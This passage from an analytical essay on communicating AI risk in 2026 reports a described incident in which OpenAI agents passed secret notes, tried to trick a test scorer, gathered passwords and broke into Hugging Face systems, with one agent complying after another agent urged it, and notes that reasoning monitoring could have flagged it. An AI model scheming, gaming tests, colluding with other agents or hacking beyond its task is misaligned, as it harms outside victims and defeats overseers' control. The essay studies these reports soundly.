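In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had been working together for months before the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). Engagious then replaced the three executives in its script with a simple account of the incident and why it was worrying. OpenAI and METR published their full reports on 26 August, after the second round, so participants heard a less complete story than a speaker could tell now.

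Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified and no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering. The researchers had not expected to need a real example to make catastrophe believable.

Participants also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks it may have encouraged this by admitting in its new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Such comparisons help people picture the danger but may mislead them about its cause. The machines in *Terminator* set out to exterminate humanity, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Engagious reports how participants felt about the incident but not how they explained it, so the groups are evidence that belief and concern grew, but not that understanding improved.

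Conservatives and liberals still differed over regulation after hearing about the incident. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

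### An example that serves both openings

A speaker can use the incident to start with either capabilities or goals, because it shows what agents can already do and also shows them working towards something nobody had asked for, which was to trick the scorer. The incident is relevant to all four premises of the argument for existential risk, but it falls well short of establishing any of them.

| Premise | What happened | What remains open |
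|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents broke into well-defended systems using flaws nobody had known about | Whether AI will outperform people at science, persuasion or business |
| Goals | Agents tried to trick the scorer instead of doing or abandoning their tasks | How often more capable systems will have unintended goals, and how harmful those goals will be |
| Power | Some agents gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group | Whether AI would seek power over people |
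| Correction | Staff saw early signs and did not prevent the attack | Whether people could stop a much more capable system |

No human directed the attack, so the story is also a reply to the father on LessWrong, who heard a warning about AI as a warning about misuse. It is also useful with people who say a program cannot want anything. The speaker can leave aside whether the agents wanted something in the human sense, and point out that they kept working towards a result after people put barriers in their way.

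But the incident does not prove the orthogonality thesis, because it involved a narrow range of intelligence and a fairly ordinary aim. The aim was to pass a test, which is close to what OpenAI had trained its models to do. OpenAI found that attempts at this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced them. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce goals its designers did not choose. It is much weaker evidence that a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to making paperclips.

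The agents' behaviour also does not reveal their final goals, if they had any. Either an agent that cared only about its score or one that had simply learned never to give up might have attacked Hugging Face.

No incident involving today's AI can settle what a far more intelligent system would do. A philosopher who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them could accept everything in the reports and still hold that view. These agents were skilled hackers, but they spent days on an attack that could not help them because they had guessed wrongly about the scorer. The philosopher could say that they were not intelligent enough to be moral, and could cite the agents that refused as a sign of what greater intelligence would bring.

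The incident is stronger evidence against a more everyday assumption, which Myers and Everett found, that a machine that understands more about right and wrong will also care more about them. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside what they were supposed to do and took part anyway. One agent decided that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. Speakers who tell the story should mention this, because listeners may otherwise conclude that the chatbot on their phone is likely to attack computer systems too.

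### How far to trust the result

Engagious did not publish its dial scores or say how many people took part. NPR's article on other groups run by the firm, *These swing voters in Nevada say they are not dismissing socialist candidates* (2026), cautions that focus groups are "not scientifically significant like polls". Two of the firm's groups in May had a total of 12 voters, according to Lopez's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready* (2026).

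If the AI groups were the same size, each round had about 12 conservatives. If, for example, 3 of the 12 in July found catastrophic risk plausible, at least 9 of the 12 in August would have had to find it plausible for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A change that large is possible, and it would be consistent with many participants being horrified, but nobody outside the firm can check without the scores. Dials also produce many readings, which can make a small test look large even though they all come from the same few people.

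A bigger problem is that Engagious changed several things at once. It removed Musk, Altman and Amodei, added the incident and admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had done poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The replacement, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the script more persuasive. Removing the executives alone might have helped with conservatives. Nobody in August heard the July script, so there was no control group to separate these effects from one another or from two more weeks of AI news.

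Engagious did not name a client in its summary either, so readers cannot tell whether whoever commissioned the work had a stake in the results. This matters most for the opposing script, which made the optimistic case for AI. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, and Engagious called many of its arguments weak, but that may reflect how the researchers wrote the script. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 32 per cent of American voters agreed with a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreed.

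Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62 per cent of voters in early October said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. News of the incident had so far not visibly changed national opinion on that question. The incident may still persuade people who hear it explained from beginning to end, as Engagious's participants did.

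As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger test of a message based on a real AI incident. One may come from Tomorrow Together, a Democratic political group that announced a $1.1 million research effort on how to talk to voters about AI after the November elections. The group's chief programme officer said that more and worse incidents are possible within a year (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*).

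In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answer questions about AI, read one of several sets of texts and then answer again. Four sets differ in whether they describe AI in human terms, and a fifth warns of severe harm to society. Researchers could use the same method to compare the effects of the Hugging Face story with those of the executives' warnings, an abstract argument about goals and a text on another subject. They could also test whether describing the agents in the story as "wanting" to escape changes people's answers.

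### Incidents in place of arguments

A speaker who cites a real incident can skip some of the strangest steps in the argument. Listeners don't have to imagine a machine breaking out of confinement, because one has done it. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said a real demonstration of danger would shift their views, and this incident comes close to being one.

People can come to see AI as riskier without an incident, though. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard that heard about AI risk in March, months before the attack, and most of those who knew only a little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk. This audience had chosen to attend a long talk, whereas Engagious's conservatives had only a short script.

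Listeners can also explain an incident away. Nolan reported that some people thought the Hugging Face attack was a publicity stunt. Others may decide that OpenAI was careless and only needs better security. There is some basis for that view, since OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning during this test and says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved that system with hindsight. To explain why better monitoring might not be enough for a more capable AI, a speaker has to return to the argument about goals and correction.

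A listener may reasonably ask whether the attack was a fluke. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which AI companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. The attack was therefore not the only case of misbehaviour, but the count does not show how often agents fail or how many of the other cases were nearly as serious.

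Campaigners who rely on incidents also have to wait for them. The next one may involve a system that people cannot stop, which would make it too late to serve as a warning. One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

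## Warnings in 2026 that AI is building AI

During 2026, AI companies told the public that their systems were doing a growing share of the work of building better ones. Campaigners who don't want to wait for the next incident can point to these statements instead.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the idea of AI building better AI to I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and at its extreme it becomes an intelligence explosion.

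### What the warnings put first

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. The company begins by explaining that it delegates more and more AI development to AI, and the first figure it gives is that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to. It discusses misalignment in one passage near the end, about a future in which AI builds its successors without people. Anthropic warns there that faults that are rare in today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until humans lose control. It also says that well-aligned models might solve the problem themselves or be wise enough to stop, which could reassure readers who already expect smarter machines to have better motives.

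In late July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It mentions the better future AI could bring, then says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability "to understand or control" the results. It doesn't explain why an AI might need controlling. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, would have preferred more explicit language about existential risk, but thought that leaving it out let more people sign. The signatories did have different views. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because they thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

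Anthropic's chief executive gave misalignment a larger role in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) opens with the diseases AI might cure and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He connects the two by arguing that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused a catastrophe.

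Twenty-two researchers published a paper on the same subject on 28 September, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) begins by observing that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. Among the dangers in its paragraph on the loss of human oversight is that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. A summary with the same title from GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, omits even that detail. It warns that superintelligent systems might escape control and marginalise humanity, but doesn't explain what would lead them to do so.

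| Text | What comes first | What it says about AI misbehaving | What the writers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI builds itself*, June | AI doing the work of AI development | Rare faults could compound over generations | The option of a slowdown that others can verify |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | The benefits of AI, then automated research | Only that people might lose control | US support for tools to pace development |
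| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Cures for disease, then self-improvement | The Hugging Face attack is one of two main reasons | Outside evaluators inside companies, then agreements on pace |
| Chan and colleagues, 28 September | AI writing most of its makers' code | Misaligned systems could corrupt their successors | Reporting, limits and emergency plans |

In November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again beginning with medicine, this time with his early career as a biologist. He proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can see what it is doing. This points towards the argument about flawed training, but Amodei presents the risk as a matter of choices that companies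 and governments can get right.

None of these texts opens with the orthogonality thesis. In a January essay, Amodei had already criticised an older style of warning, calling much AI "doomerism" "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The 2026 texts start with code, engineers and ordinary office work, which sound like neither, and lead up to the strong claim about self-improvement. That claim may still sound like science fiction, as it did to the newcomer who stopped reading about the intelligence explosion in 2022.

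### Minutes, hours and weeks

The most useful example for a general audience is the length of the tasks AI can do, because anyone who has had a job can understand it without knowing how AI works. Anthropic measures length by how long a software task takes a person. By Anthropic's account, the best Claude model could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that.

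Anthropic says the figure now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. Between March 2025 and March 2026 it doubled three times, from an hour and a half to 3, 6 and then 12 hours. The next table continues both rates from there, counting 40 hours as a working week.

| Date | If task length doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
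| March 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| March 2027 | 96 hours, or over two working weeks | 39 hours, or about one |
| March 2028 | 768 hours, or 19 working weeks | 129 hours, or about three |

The example shows how growth compounds and how much a forecast depends on the growth rate. After two years, tasks are six times as long under the faster trend as under the slower one.

By these three examples, progress was faster in the first year than in the second. Task length grew from four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, about four and a half doublings, or one every 2.7 months. Three models are too few to establish either a slowdown or an acceleration, but a speaker who uses them should be ready for a careful listener to ask about this. Anthropic's word "reliably" needs explaining too. According to a footnote, the measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time,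 although the trend looks the same at 80 per cent.

The claim is short enough for a headline. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's statement that each new Claude could be built by the one before it. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explained in one paragraph that AI already helps to write software and analyse experiments, and that the gains could compound if it came to improve the next generation with little human involvement. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

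Journalists reported the other parts of the message less accurately. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly reported Amodei's point about self-improvement, including that it was not yet fully autonomous. But it described the attack on Hugging Face as the misbehaviour of one agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, when Hugging Face was the victim. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* similarly called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Amodei's label, "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", may have contributed to the mistake.

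Reporters also simplified what the companies and their employees were asking for. Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow down or pause, and that it expected to do so itself if its rivals verifiably did the same. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also included the claim that the company "urges a global pause on development". The July signatories wanted tools for pacing AI, but CNN's headline was *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). These are only a few articles, and The Decoder and Business Standard both explained that the employees had not called for a pause. Still, a speaker who wants listeners to remember a conditional request will probably have to repeat it.

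Reports on the paper by Chan and colleagues gave extinction very different amounts of attention. Chan and colleagues mention it once, as an extreme outcome, in their discussion of risks. Olson (2026) took the headline *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* from the paper's conclusion. In South Korea, Choi (2026) put extinction in the headline, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, which means roughly "The age of AI developing AI: 'an intelligence explosion would mean human extinction'".

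Wide coverage does not show that readers changed their minds. Reuters' polling found no visible change in voters' fears by early October, and neither Grace and Young's survey nor Soares's talk at Harvard tested the self-improvement claim on its own. Hoes and Gilardi's headline method would suit such a test well. Researchers could show some readers headlines about AI building AI, some headlines about AI acquiring goals that nobody chose, some both and some neither, then compare the groups' fear and their beliefs about AI's motives.

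### Why speed should worry anyone

Faster progress is alarming only if what people build may go wrong. Amodei himself predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so some listeners will see faster progress as good news, especially since, in experiments, describing an AI as more intelligent tended to raise people's trust in it.

Ord notes that AI may speed up its own development relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond, which leaves less time for correction. Suppose engineers need six months to find and fix a subtle fault in a model's goals. If a new generation arrives once a year, they finish before the next one. If one arrives every five weeks, the faulty model has time to help build five generations before they fix it. The example doesn't show that such a fault exists, so a speaker has to establish that separately,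 with the training argument or an incident.

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers, and two of them don't require a misaligned AI with goals of its own. Criminals could get dangerous tools before anyone has prepared defences. For instance, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to patients one at a time. A government or company could also use a small lead in AI to overwhelm everyone else. Both dangers involve people misusing AI, so if an audience mainly fears misuse, the self-improvement claim may alarm it without changing what it fears.

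### Figures that only the companies can check

Most of the evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves, including two Anthropic figures that outsiders cannot recalculate. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite the second figure, that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

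Anthropic qualifies its evidence quite heavily, but mostly further down than a casual reader will get. It reports the eightfold rise in code near the top without comment. Much later, it calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines, not their quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic expects the real figure to be lower, partly because other research has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

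Another of its tests shows how much a result can depend on what researchers choose to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. In 64 per cent of cases, a separate Claude that knew how the work had turned out judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic reports both results and says the first is not a like-for-like comparison, but it could easily be misquoted as showing that AI now beats human researchers at choosing the next step.

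Even accurate figures about code don't directly measure how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if 80 per cent of the time needed to build a model goes on work that AI does ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times as fast. Writing code is only one part of building a model, so the real effect of automating 80 per cent of the code could be much smaller. Anthropic already faces this problem, because its staff struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

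Chan and colleagues examine what it would take for AI progress to speed itself up despite such limits. As AI improves, it adds to the effective number of researchers, but further discoveries get harder to make. The balance between these effects is called *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

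Chan and colleagues attach major caveats to that calculation. The estimates of *r* are very uncertain, and nobody knows whether experiments will need ever more computing power. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, while the example fits a year of progress into five weeks. Researchers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but there is little evidence of how far that could go. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. They think newer systems are probably approaching that level, but a speaker who says the explosion has begun is claiming more than they do.

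Some of the evidence is independent, since METR, which runs the tests of task length, is not an AI company. In another project, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a measured performance gap on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. But Anthropic ran that project, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The 22 authors include distinguished academics, but they too rely on the companies' figures. They sensibly conclude that governments should require companies to report such data and pay outsiders to check it. In outreach, someone who doubts the figures can therefore support this request, one of the main ones, without first accepting the claim that AI is building AI.

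### A warning or an advertisement

Critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings about the growing power of its AI are meant to attract investors. Nolan noted that the June warning came as the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar point about the September essay, writing that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was boasting to investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one extreme in how people read the essay, with the view that pacing AI is nowhere near enough at the other.

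The suspicion is reasonable, particularly about capability claims, because "our AI now builds AI" is good news for an investor. A company that wanted only publicity could say that and leave out the warning that its AI may acquire goals nobody chose, which is harder to sell. By that standard, Amodei's September essay is less like an advertisement than the June text, since Amodei admits in it that similar but less severe incidents than the Hugging Face attack had happened at Anthropic.

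Commercial interest also doesn't make a claim false. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, and objected mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. Some of the people giving the warning have no AI company to promote. Bengio and Hinton signed the September paper as academics, as did the reinforcement-learning researcher Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts. An advocate addressing people who suspect hype would do better to quote these academics than a chief executive, but that may not be enough, because appeals to authority have done badly in tests.

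### Forecasts that expire

Unlike the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't go out of date, a prediction about the near future can publicly fail. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic suggested in June that AI could do tasks lasting days by the end of 2026 and weeks in 2027. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI takes over research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

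All of these statements are about what AI could be able to do. If no botnet appears by September 2027, Amodei's warning may still have been right, because capable agents might have behaved well or companies might have contained them. But many listeners will remember only that someone predicted the internet would fall, and they may be harder to reach next time.

The forecasts about task length will also be hard to confirm. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what its tests could measure. The same tests couldn't show whether a later model can manage tasks that take a week.

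Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. A listener who remembers those calls may ask why this time is different. He answers that today's models cheat, deceive and hack well enough for researchers to learn from them, so an extra year or two would now be useful. That is a better reason for urgency than a date, because people can already observe the behaviour.

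If a speaker gives no forecast at all, people may agree that AI is dangerous but assume it is a problem for later generations. A speaker can reduce the risk of a wrong forecast by predicting abilities rather than disasters, giving a range instead of a single year, and saying in advance what would count as evidence of a slowdown. Anthropic did part of this in its June text by describing a future in which the trend levels off because ideas, chips or electricity run short, though it thought that unlikely.

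### Giving leaders a reason to race

The most serious objection is that the self-improvement claim may encourage leaders to race. Chan and colleagues fear that whoever first automates AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and a president who believes this could take it as a reason to get there first. Alberto reports that after Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto writes, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

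The employees behind the July statement wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

A leader's beliefs about control change the calculation. The numbers below are invented and rate the outcome for one country from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

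| What the leader believes | Own choice | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner can control its AI | Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| The winner can control its AI | Race | 4 | 2 |
| The winner will lose control of its AI | Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| The winner will lose control of its AI | Race | 1 | 0 |

In both columns, a leader gains by racing if they expect to control the AI (the first pair of rows) and by slowing down if they expect to lose control (the second pair). Hearing that AI will soon be enormously powerful doesn't make a leader who expects to control it expect to lose control. Only the part of the argument about goals and correction can do that.

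Doubt alone may not be enough to make a leader slow down. With these numbers, a leader who thinks the chance of losing control is below one in three still does better by racing, even if the rival has slowed down. Against such a rival, racing gives an average result of 4 − 3*q*, where *q* is that chance, and slowing down gives 3. A leader who rated a loss of control as far worse than anything else in the table would stop racing at a much smaller risk, at least if the rival had also slowed down.

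The American political response was mixed. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord it published recommended measures similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. But national security had shaped the response since the summer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called Anthropic's June text arguably the most important recent development involving the company, and discussed it alongside a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models.

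Amodei combines the two messages. He wants Washington to negotiate with Beijing about safety while keeping advanced chips out of China, and he wrote in November that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. A politician who already wants to win the AI race can quote that sentence and ignore the limits on how fast AI is developed.
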